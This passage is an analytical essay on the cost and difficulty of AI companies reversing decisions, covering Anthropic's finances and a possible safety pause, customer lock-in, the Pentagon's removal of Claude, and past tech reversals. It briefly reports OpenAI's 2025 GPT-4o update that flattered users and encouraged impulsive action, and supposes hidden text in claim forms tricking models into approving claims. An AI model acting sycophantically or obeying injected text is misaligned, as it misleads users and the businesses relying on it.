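Anthropic's customers have promised much less than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers were still committed to about $10.8 billion of future business under existing contracts. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

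Anthropic had $70.7 billion of obligations due in the year from September 30. Its third-quarter revenue of just under $17 billion comes to $67.8 billion a year, so even with no other costs, it would need growth or savings to pay. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the second, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026).

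Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. This protects Anthropic against weak demand, but not necessarily during a deliberate pause, when revenue could fall below anything in the forecasts.

Anthropic has also been offering discounts to business customers who sign multi-year contracts that commit them to minimum spending. These contracts would make a pause more affordable, as long as Anthropic could keep supplying what it had promised. They would also make it harder for customers who disliked Anthropic's decisions to leave.

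### How long a company can afford a pause

Suppose an AI company has $24 billion in cash and revenue of $60 billion a year. Each year it spends $40 billion on fixed computing payments and $10 billion on other costs, leaving a profit of $10 billion. If it decides on a safety pause that cuts its revenue by 30%, or $18 billion a year, it loses $8 billion a year and its cash lasts three years.

The number of years is

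T = C / [F + O − S − (1 − p)R],

where C is cash, F the fixed payments, O other costs, S any income from reselling computing, p the share of revenue lost and R the original revenue. If the bottom of the fraction is zero or less, the company can pause for as long as it likes. Without resale, that is true here if the pause removes no more than a sixth of revenue.

A company that trains less has spare computing capacity. Suppose a quarter of its capacity costs $10 billion a year, and its suppliers let it resell that quarter at 60% of cost. Suppose that in a market downturn, buyers would pay only 20% of cost and the company would also lose $6 billion in revenue.

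| Situation | Yearly deficit | Time until cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Pause alone | $8 billion | 3 years |
| Pause with resale at 60% of cost | $2 billion | 12 years |
| Market fall with resale at 20% of cost | $12 billion | 2 years |
| Market fall with no resale | $14 billion | 1.7 years |
| Pause alone, with fixed payments rising by $10 billion each year | $8 billion, then $18 billion | 1.9 years |

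If half of the $24 billion were conditional and the investor could withhold it, the company would have only about ten months of cash after a market fall in which it could resell nothing.

Reselling computing capacity is least useful when many companies pause at once, such as after a new danger or regulation affects the whole industry, because they will all have spare capacity and few buyers. A company that pauses alone can probably get a better price, but the buyer may be a competitor that uses the capacity to train the kind of model the seller thought too dangerous. The pause would then lose much of its safety benefit.

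The correction window is also shorter than the table shows. If raising new money takes six months, the company in the first row must start raising it within two and a half years. Investors will probably offer worse terms by then.

A similar rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's money would last about 3.7 years if revenue stayed at 70% of its third-quarter pace. The company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, and then raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Revenue would be about $47.5 billion a year, $23 billion less than its obligations in the first year. After that, obligations would average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, leaving it about $70 billion short each year. Salaries and other costs would use up the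 money sooner, and canceling contracts would make it last longer.

### What public shareholders can expect

Selling shares brings in cash that the company never has to repay, but it also gives the company new owners. A listed company has to publish regular accounts and tell investors about risks that matter to them, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. A listed company therefore has less room to change course quietly.

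Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors do not have to choose whatever makes shareholders the most money. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse an offer like the one Musk made for Twitter in 2022. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Musk's price was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner.

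But shareholders can still influence the company without suing it. If they sell and the price falls, Anthropic will have to issue more shares to raise the same amount, and its employees' pay will be worth less. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that investors check whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target.

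Anthropic warned investors that it might develop AI more slowly. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company saying that regulation it supports could affect when it releases models and slow its growth. Such warnings make it harder for shareholders to argue later that a delay surprised them. Mills reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that AI capabilities could advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did.

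### Share sales as closing events

Anthropic could have canceled the offering until it set the price on November 18, losing little more than fees, time and some credibility. To reverse it now, someone would have to buy back the public's shares. That becomes more expensive with the expiry of lock-ups, agreements that stop employees and earlier investors from selling for a set time.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the dates and the number of shares. The last column below is the total multiplied by $88.30, the closing price on November 20.

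| Date | Additional shares that holders may sell | Total the public could own | Cost to buy them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19 | 315 million, plus 1,127 million in the offering | 1.44 billion | $127 billion |
| December 15 | 303 million | 1.75 billion | $154 billion |
| January 5 | 303 million | 2.05 billion | $181 billion |
| January 19 | 353 million | 2.40 billion | $212 billion |
| February 2 | 353 million | 2.75 billion | $243 billion |
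| Two trading days after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion | 4.45 billion | $393 billion |

The cost could therefore almost double in eleven weeks, and triple once Anthropic reports its annual results. The share counts are upper estimates of how many shares will reach the public, because many holders won't sell. But a buyer would probably have to offer more than the market price.

The first group of 315 million shares belonged to directors, officers, employees and consultants other than the founders. These holders could sell up to 10% of their combined holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The later groups also include shares held by business partners.

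These dates can affect a decision to pause. In early December, employees who plan to sell shares on December 15 have a strong reason to want bad news delayed two weeks. OpenAI's staff were hoping to sell shares when they forced Altman's return in 2023. But if the board has already decided on a costly pause, employees who know about it can't legally sell until the company announces it. A board that expects to make such a decision should therefore do so well before a sale date or bar staff from trading. After a sale, employees have less to lose from a pause and the buyers of their shares have more.

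### The case that money makes a company freer

Anthropic's first weeks as a public company provide some evidence for the opposite view. On November 30, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news. Mowshowitz's prediction that Anthropic would not slow down on its own proved at least partly wrong within five weeks.

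Anthropic has enough cash for years, and its founders hold a majority of general votes, so other shareholders cannot remove them for making an unpopular decision. Anthropic can therefore risk angering its investors more easily than a startup that needs new funding every few months. This argument is convincing for a short delay.

This is less convincing for a long delay. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so the delay removed far less than 30% of its revenue. About $8 billion of payments fall due in an average six weeks, whether or not the company is training a new model. One rise in the share price is also weak evidence of how investors would react to a year without new products. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay before the offering that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

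Large reserves also tend to bring larger obligations. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing. But a company that can always raise more money can also keep promising more of it to suppliers. Even with the proceeds of the offering, Anthropic's cash covers less than a quarter of its $900.9 billion in obligations. The founders' votes don't limit what Google or Amazon can demand under a contract.

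### Supply deals that companies cut or revised

The other opposing argument is that companies often renegotiate contracts, as several did in AI computing in 2025 and 2026. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled data center leases totaling a couple of hundred megawatts. A month later, they said Microsoft had abandoned projects totaling about two gigawatts in the United States and Europe. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped a plan to expand their data center site in Abilene, Texas, and that Meta was considering renting the space instead.

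Other revisions increased the buyer's obligations. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, and either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. By October the planned payments had grown to $3.1 billion a month, and neither side could give notice before early 2027. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google also rose, from about $114.5 billion in the October 26 filing to $121.3 billion a week later.

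None of these examples involves a supplier giving up a large, signed minimum commitment because an AI company wanted to slow down for safety. Nvidia and OpenAI had only a letter of intent. At Abilene, another company was interested in the space. Suppliers lose little by being flexible while other customers are waiting, but they have much more reason to enforce a contract when demand falls and the buyer most needs relief.

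Google and Amazon might be more accommodating because they own shares in Anthropic, and those shares would lose most of their value if Anthropic became insolvent. They would probably still want something in return, such as more shares or a longer contract, as Microsoft did with OpenAI.

A company has more bargaining power before it signs a contract. It could ask for the right to suspend some payments if its board halts training for safety reasons, and the supplier could charge a fee for that right. In the pause example, suspending a fifth of the fixed payments would save $8 billion a year and eliminate the deficit. If the supplier charged $1 billion for each year of the pause, the company's $24 billion would last 24 years instead of three.

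## Building AI products into customers' work and daily life

An AI company can usually withdraw a hosted model without anyone's consent, and its engineers can redirect all requests to another model within about a day. Customers then have to change their software and habits, which can take months, and they may object strongly enough that the company brings the old model back.

### What customers build around a model

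Suppose an insurer uses a hosted model to sort claims. Its software sends each claim to the model with written instructions and expects an answer in a fixed format. The insurer's engineers have spent months rewording the instructions to prevent particular mistakes. Another model that is better at most tasks may still write dates differently or refuse to process claims that describe serious injuries. The engineers would have to repeat their tests to find these problems.

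Customers sometimes have to do this work on the supplier's timetable. In February 2026, Patel (2026), in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, asked on a Microsoft support site whether a model would disappear on March 31, adding, "I need to switch it before my prod goes down." ("Prod" is the live system that a business runs on.)

| What ties the customer to a model | What changing models requires |
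|---|---|
| Code and instructions fitted to its behavior | Rewriting them and repeating the tests |
| Staff routines | Training staff to spot the new model's mistakes |
| Saved chats, files and fine-tuned versions | Exporting the data and fine-tuning again |
| Security approvals | Testing and approval of the new model |
| An exclusive distribution contract | Waiting for it to end or paying to leave |
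| Users' attachment | A replacement that users will accept |

A customer that fine-tunes a closed model can't take the fine-tuned version to another supplier. It has to recreate it there, which it can do only if it kept the training examples. An exclusive contract can also restrict customers who never signed it. Until Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms in April 2026, businesses that wanted OpenAI's models from a large cloud company generally had to use Microsoft's cloud.

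### Depending on a supplier and depending on AI

The insurer once had 100 people handling 30,000 claims a month. Now the model handles 24,000 of them, and 20 people handle the 6,000 hardest. If the supplier withdraws the model and the insurer needs six weeks to move to another, about 36,000 claims will pile up. Almost none will if the insurer has a second supplier's model tested and ready.

But suppose researchers find that hidden text in a claim form can trick every available model into approving the claim. A second supplier would not help, because the insurer would need 80 more trained people. Having several suppliers may have made the problem worse, if it led managers to think they could safely let experienced staff go.

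An AI company that withdraws a dangerous product will therefore probably lose the customers who can easily switch to another, though the withdrawal will do them little harm. It may keep the customers who can't switch, but their work will suffer while they wait for a replacement.

### Two reversals involving GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fueled their anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers.

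Four months later OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI reversed this decision too.

| | The flattering update | The removal of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect | April 24–25, 2025 | August 7, 2025 |
| OpenAI began to reverse it | April 27–28 | August 8 |
| Earlier model back | April 29 | By August 13, for paying users |
| How long users had had what OpenAI took away | Up to five days | Almost 15 months |
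| Later outcome | OpenAI kept the earlier version | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 |

The April correction took about five days. OpenAI took three days to notice the problem. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which immediately reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, partly to avoid causing new faults. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

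OpenAI could have avoided the problem by not launching. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and it went ahead because automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and said it would block future launches over behavior problems even when the measurements looked good. The rollback did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice, and ChatGPT had about 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

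Both reversals were technically simple because OpenAI still had the earlier model. In April, almost everyone who complained wanted the old version back, and the new one was too recent for anyone to have built anything around it. In August, OpenAI wanted people to move to GPT-5, but some subscribers had come to rely on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI (2026), they said they needed more time to move creative work and preferred the older model's warmth. Businesses whose own software used GPT-4o had less reason to complain because OpenAI left that access in place.

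Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as known for a people-pleasing style. If that style helped create the attachment, the fault OpenAI corrected in April also made a milder version of the model harder to withdraw. A company that suspects its product encourages unhealthy attachment therefore has good reason to act early, because the most attached users will object most.

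OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for good 190 days after its first attempt. In the meantime, it had made newer models warmer and let users adjust their style. On January 29, 2026, it announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it would retire the model in 15 days. Altman had promised the previous August to give plenty of notice. The 0.1% figure understates how many people cared, because only paying subscribers could choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day.

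### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

A much harder case came in 2026, when the US Department of Defense had to remove Anthropic's Claude from working military systems. Defense and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, partly through Maven, a Palantir system that sorts intelligence and helps select targets. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26.

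On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that had built it into their work, like the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might let an adversary spy on or sabotage military systems. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which made the deadline September 1.

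| Date in 2026 | Progress | Days since February 27 |
|---|---|---|
| March 17 | Pentagon's AI chief says it will take over a month to start replacing Claude in operations in Iran | 18 |
| June 8 | Pentagon is testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | 101 |
| August 26 | About 90% removed | 180 |
| September 10 | Still about 90%, with Maven finished "months ago" | 195 |
| October 5 | BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | 220 |

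These dates come from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (2026), Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), and 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean report on the BBC's story. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but 정 reports that the work took about two months longer because Claude was part of several systems. The dates in the table suggest a shorter delay of at most five weeks. The last tenth of the work took up to 40 days, about twice the average for each earlier tenth, though the 90% figures are officials' rough estimates.

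The Pentagon found another supplier within hours of blacklisting Anthropic, when OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks, Scientific American reports. But the Pentagon and its cloud companies approve each new Claude model for operations only after testing its security and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Other companies' models presumably had to pass similar checks. Contractors also had to rebuild products that used Claude. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in Iran, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

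Civilian agencies that mainly gave staff access to Claude stopped using it much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. These dates show how quickly an agency can close an account, but not how much of their work staff then had to do another way.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Anthropic delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it could not access, alter or shut down that copy. Anthropic therefore could not have sped up the process by switching Claude off. A supplier that lets customers run a model on their own secure computers gives up much of the control it would normally have by hosting the model itself.

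### Exceptions and court cases

The ban was narrower in practice than the February announcements had suggested. Hegseth had barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. By April, after the first court rulings, contractors could use Claude for work outside defense contracts, and other agencies could use it too, according to MeriTalk. The government also wanted Anthropic's newer Mythos model for cybersecurity. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using it in April. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by June, agencies were asking the White House for guidance on using the model.

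Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, a federal judge suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The judge found that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticizing it. The government had argued that Anthropic might sabotage or disable its models during a war, but the judge found no evidence that the company could do so after delivering them.

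The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation, so the removal could continue. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

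A win for Anthropic would formally reverse the designation, but the Pentagon might not return as a customer. The California judge's March order said the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, most of the work had already moved to other companies, which now have the approvals and trained users that once favored Anthropic.

It is also unclear how long Anthropic had to reverse its own refusal. Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. Talks continued, and on March 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading them, wrote that the two sides were "very close." But government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what its contract allowed. If the Pentagon really believed that, accepting its terms after February would not have been enough.

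Michael told reporters in September that the change had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. He had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had reason to describe the change favorably, and the Pentagon has not published what it cost. He also said it had been a mistake to depend on a single model. The department's general AI website now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Having several suppliers makes the military less dependent on any one of them, but it does not reduce the military's dependence on AI.

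The Pentagon had advantages that most customers lack, including a large budget, several rivals eager to replace Anthropic and an offer from Amodei to help with the move. But it also had stricter security checks than most businesses and was fighting a war. Its seven months are therefore a poor guide to how long an ordinary company would need, but they show that a customer can sign a contract with a new supplier long before it has a working replacement.

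### How often customers change suppliers

Changes in market share can make switching look more common than it is. A supplier can lose share because new customers choose its rivals, even if most of its existing customers stay. In July 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of businesses' spending on and use of hosted models had fallen from 50% to 25% since late 2023. But only 11% of the 150 technical managers it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had changed nothing.

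Another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. But a business that uses one model to write software and another to answer customers may not be able to swap them. Both surveys are small and more than a year old, and both firms invest in AI companies. Neither survey measured how long changing suppliers took or what it cost.

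A customer can estimate the cost of changing supplier. Suppose a business uses a model for 40 tasks, and each task would need three days of rewriting and five days of testing, at $1,000 a day. Running both models side by side during the change costs another $100,000, so the total is $420,000. If the new supplier saves $20,000 a month, the business recovers that cost in 21 months.

The best time to change suppliers is when the current one retires its model. The business will have to repeat its $200,000 of tests anyway, so changing supplier adds only $220,000 and pays for itself in 11 months. Frequent retirements inconvenience customers but also make it easier for them to leave.

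### Signs that a product is becoming hard to remove

Customers can measure how much they depend on an AI product before they need to leave it. An AI company considering withdrawing a product can ask its largest customers for the same measurements.

| Warning sign | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| No tested replacement | Run a week of real requests through another model and count how many answers pass the usual tests |
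| No manual fallback | Turn the model off for part of a day and compare the work completed with a normal day |
| Staff losing skills | Have staff handle a sample of cases without AI every six months and compare their speed and errors |
| A contract longer than the model's life | Compare the contract's end date with the model's announced or likely retirement date |
| Data that the customer can't move | Export everything and try to load it into another product |
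| Slow approvals | Count the days between requesting and approving the last new model |
| Hidden uses | Compare the official list of uses with network records and contractors' answers |
| Several products relying on one supplier | Add up the share of work that would stop if that supplier's models did |
| Strong user attachment | Make the replacement the default for a small group and count how many switch back |

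A contract can outlast a model. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, about four months after releasing it. A customer signing for a year or more should therefore ask for the right to test each successor and to end the contract if one fails. OpenAI also offers organizations temporary access to some older models, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, but this only delays the work of switching to a newer model.

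The customer can then compare its lead time with the notice it can expect. If exporting data takes 5 days, rewriting 20, testing 15 and approval 30, the customer needs 70 days unless some steps can overlap. The 15 days' notice that OpenAI gave ChatGPT users for GPT-4o would be 55 days too short. The three months it gave for GPT-5, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), would leave about 20 days to spare.

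A hospital or bank testing whether it can work without a model should start small, such as by turning it off for one team for an hour while keeping it ready to turn back on. It can extend the test once staff have fixed whatever went wrong. If managers think even the first test would be too dangerous, the product is already very hard to remove, and they should build a manual fallback before using the model for more work.

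## What earlier technology companies managed to undo

Most attempts by AI companies to reverse decisions are too recent for their outcomes to be known. Older technology companies made comparable decisions, and some of the consequences took a decade or more to appear. The table compares six cases. Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis have separate rows because they made the same kind of decision with different results. Times run from the original decision to its formal reversal or the end of the attempt.

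| Decision | When the problem became clear | Who tried to reverse it | Time taken | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM sells a PC that others can copy, August 1981 | By 1986, as copies took its customers | IBM | Tried after 5 years 8 months, and failed | Control of its own new models | Control of the PC standard |
| Facebook gives apps data about users' friends, May 2007 | By December 2011, in an Irish audit | Facebook | Almost 8 years | Control of future access | Copies that developers had made |
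| Elastic drops its open-source license, February 2021 | Elastic expected a fork from the start | Elastic | 3 years 7 months | Open-source status | Users and developers of the fork |
| HashiCorp does the same, August 2023 | Within days, when developers protested | Outside developers | Not reversed | Nothing at HashiCorp | A single shared project |
| Redis does the same, March 2024 | Within 8 days, when the fork appeared | Redis | 13 months | Open-source status | Outside developers who had left |
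| Unity announces a fee per game installation, September 2023 | Within 5 days | Unity, after customers protested | 10 days in part, a year in full | Its old pricing system | Customers who had moved |
| Google starts a censored search site in China, January 2006 | By January 2010, after a cyberattack | Google | 4 years 2 months | Freedom to stop censoring | Most of its Chinese search business |
| Facebook buys Instagram, April 2012 | The US government sued in December 2020 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Failed in court after 13 years | Nothing | An independent Instagram |

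### IBM's PC

IBM built its first personal computer mostly from standard parts to save time and money. It published the technical details and let Microsoft sell the operating system to other manufacturers. The main obstacle to copying the computer was the BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine and controls its hardware. Compaq and others wrote their own versions without using IBM's code, and IBM could not stop them.

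The decision looked excellent at first. IBM's PC revenue reached $4 billion by 1984, according to Hackaday's *The IBM PC That Broke IBM* (2017), while the entire personal computer market had been worth $150 million in 1979. But cheaper copies, called clones, cut IBM's market share from 76% in 1983 to 26% in 1986, according to TechRadar's *A comprehensive history of the PC*.

In April 1987 IBM replaced all its PCs with a new range, the PS/2. IBM held many patents on Micro Channel, the new system for connecting expansion cards, and expected clone makers to pay license fees for it. According to *The IBM PC* in Communications of the ACM, few people thought the old design would last long without IBM. But Micro Channel did not accept older cards, as The Digital Antiquarian explains, and customers could keep theirs by buying a clone. The clone makers went on improving the old design together, and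 by 1994 IBM was no longer the largest PC maker.

IBM had probably lost control of the PC design before it launched the PS/2. In 1986 Compaq put Intel's newest processor into the old design before IBM did, and other companies soon copied Compaq. IBM could still design a different computer, but its rivals no longer needed to follow. IBM may still have been right not to keep the PC closed in 1981, since a closed machine might have sold far fewer units.

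### Facebook's data about friends

When Facebook opened its site to outside apps in 2007, people who installed an app could also give it information about their friends. Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversaw Facebook's European business, raised the problem in an audit in December 2011. On April 30, 2014, Facebook announced it would end this access. New apps lost it immediately, while existing apps kept it for another year.

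One of the existing apps belonged to Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University. In the summer of 2014, after Facebook's announcement, Kogan used it to collect data for the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. About 270,000 people installed the app. Facebook later estimated that the app might have obtained information about as many as 87 million people, or more than 300 for each installation.

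After the Guardian reported on the data in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan and the firm delete it. Both said they had, but in March 2018 newspapers reported that copies remained. Facebook could close its own system, but it could not inspect other people's computers for copies. In 2019 it agreed to pay the FTC a $5 billion penalty for privacy violations, which did not recover any of the data.

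The year's notice was reasonable for developers who needed to rewrite their apps, but it also gave Kogan time to copy the data. Facebook could have cut off the data about friends immediately and given developers a year to adjust to its other changes. A company closing access to anything that people can copy should set the notice period by considering what the least trustworthy recipient could do in that time.

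### Three software licenses

Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each owned a popular open-source program. Other companies, especially cloud providers such as Amazon, could sell access to these programs without paying the owner. All three switched to licenses that restricted this. *Freeriding and Rebellion* (Dawn Foster and Matt Germonprez, 2026) found that companies justified such one-sided changes by accusing others of freeriding, or benefiting without contributing. After the change, anyone could still take the last open version and continue developing it.

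Outsiders released a fork sooner after each license change. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) dates Elastic's change to February 3, 2021, and Amazon's fork, OpenSearch, to 68 days later. HashiCorp changed the license of Terraform, a program for setting up computing systems, on August 10, 2023. The OpenTofu fork followed 26 days later under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Redis changed the license of its database program, also called Redis, on March 20, 2024, and the Valkey fork followed eight days later.

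Valkey's founders could act quickly because they already knew the code. According to Valkey's *History*, they were six active Redis contributors from six companies, including Amazon, Google and Alibaba. In the year before the license change, 12 regular contributors from outside Redis made 54% of the changes to its code, according to slides from the software conference FOSDEM. Six months after the change, no outsiders were contributing regularly. HashiCorp had much less outside work to lose, since its own employees had written more than 93% of the changed lines in Terraform. The 31 people who contributed regularly to OpenTofu in its first year had not worked on Terraform before.

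Elastic returned to open source in August 2024 and Redis in May 2025, both by adding the AGPL as a license option. The AGPL lets anyone use and sell the software, but people who offer a modified version over a network must publish their changes. The companies' original licenses lacked that condition, so neither company fully restored its earlier terms. The people working on Valkey, a fork of Redis, also had no reason to stop. Valkey had over 700 contributors by the time Redis returned, according to The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source*.

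Neither company describes the original change as a plain mistake. Elastic wrote that it had known a fork would follow and that the change "worked," because Amazon now invests in its own fork and customers are less likely to confuse the two products. Redis's chief executive wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (Trollope, 2025) that the change "achieved our goal" but hurt the company's relationship with its community. Both companies had good reason to present a retreat as a success. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) reports that the analyst Rachel Stephens compared the financial results of several companies that had made such changes and found no evidence that the changes affected those results.

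HashiCorp has not reversed its license change, although a public manifesto in 2023 asked it "to return Terraform to a fully open source license," as LWN reported. IBM bought HashiCorp in February 2025 and kept the license restrictions. The restrictions affect only companies that would sell Terraform in competition with IBM's own products, according to Spacelift's *Terraform License Change (BUSL/BSL)*. Most customers therefore had no legal need to leave, so IBM had little reason to remove the restrictions.

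### Unity's runtime fee

Unity makes a game engine, the software developers use to build games. On September 12, 2023, it announced that developers would pay a fee each time someone installed a game that had passed certain sales and installation thresholds. The fee would also apply to games already on sale, which developers had priced without expecting it.

Unity apologized for its Runtime Fee five days after announcing it (Chandler, 2023, *Unity apologizes & backtracks on universally-hated Runtime Fees update*). On September 22 it exempted existing games and those earning less than $1 million a year from the fee, and let developers pay 2.5% of revenue instead if that was cheaper (Whitten, 2023, *An open letter to our community*). The chief executive left in October. The next permanent chief executive, Bromberg, canceled the fee exactly a year after Unity first announced it (2024, *A message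 to our community*).

Cancelling the fee cost Unity no existing income because the revised fee applied only to games made with the next major version of the engine, which Unity had not yet launched. Unity also raised its subscription prices, by 8% for the Pro plan and 25% for the Enterprise plan, so customers did not return to exactly the same terms as before.

Some customers had already left. The studio Mega Crit had spent more than two years making *Slay the Spire 2* with Unity, and said it would move unless Unity completely withdrew the changes and added legal protections. Unity's partial retreat did not satisfy the studio, which rebuilt the game with Godot, a free open-source engine. The game sold over three million copies in its first week in 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Slay the Spire 2 is one of the year's biggest hits*.

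It is unclear how many others left. Godot's share of games in one large game-making contest rose from 13% in 2021 to 39% in 2025, according to GameDiscoverCo's *How's PC game engine usage changing*, but part of the rise may have come before the fee. In GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry*, 30% of developers surveyed named Unity as their main engine, but GDC warns that changes to the survey make comparisons with earlier years difficult.

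### Google in China

Google started google.cn in January 2006 and removed results that the Chinese government prohibited. It argued that a censored service would still give people more information than its main site, which was often slow or blocked in China. It also told users when it had removed results and kept its email and blogging services out of the country so it would not have to hand over private data. Google said it would reconsider if it could not meet its aims.

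These precautions made it easier for Google to leave China. On January 12, 2010, the company disclosed a cyberattack from China and attempts to get into the email accounts of human rights activists. It also said it would stop censoring its search results in China. After 69 days of talks with the Chinese government, it began redirecting visitors from its Chinese site to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. China supplied only a small part of Google's revenue, so the company could afford the loss.

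Google could stop censoring without anyone's permission, but the Chinese government decided whether people could reach the Hong Kong site. Google had held about a third of the Chinese search market and lost most of it over the next few years, largely to its rival Baidu.

Google found it harder to reverse its exit from China than its entry. In 2017 it began work on Dragonfly, a censored search app for the country. After The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018, more than a thousand employees signed a letter of protest. In July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had ended the project. Because Google had left China, its own staff expected it to stay out, an expectation they did not have when it entered in 2006.

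### Facebook's purchase of Instagram

Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in April 2012. Two months earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had written that in buying companies like Instagram, "what we're really buying is time," according to ARY News' *Meta emerges victorious in FTC lawsuit over Instagram and WhatsApp acquisitions*. The FTC reviewed the purchase and allowed it.

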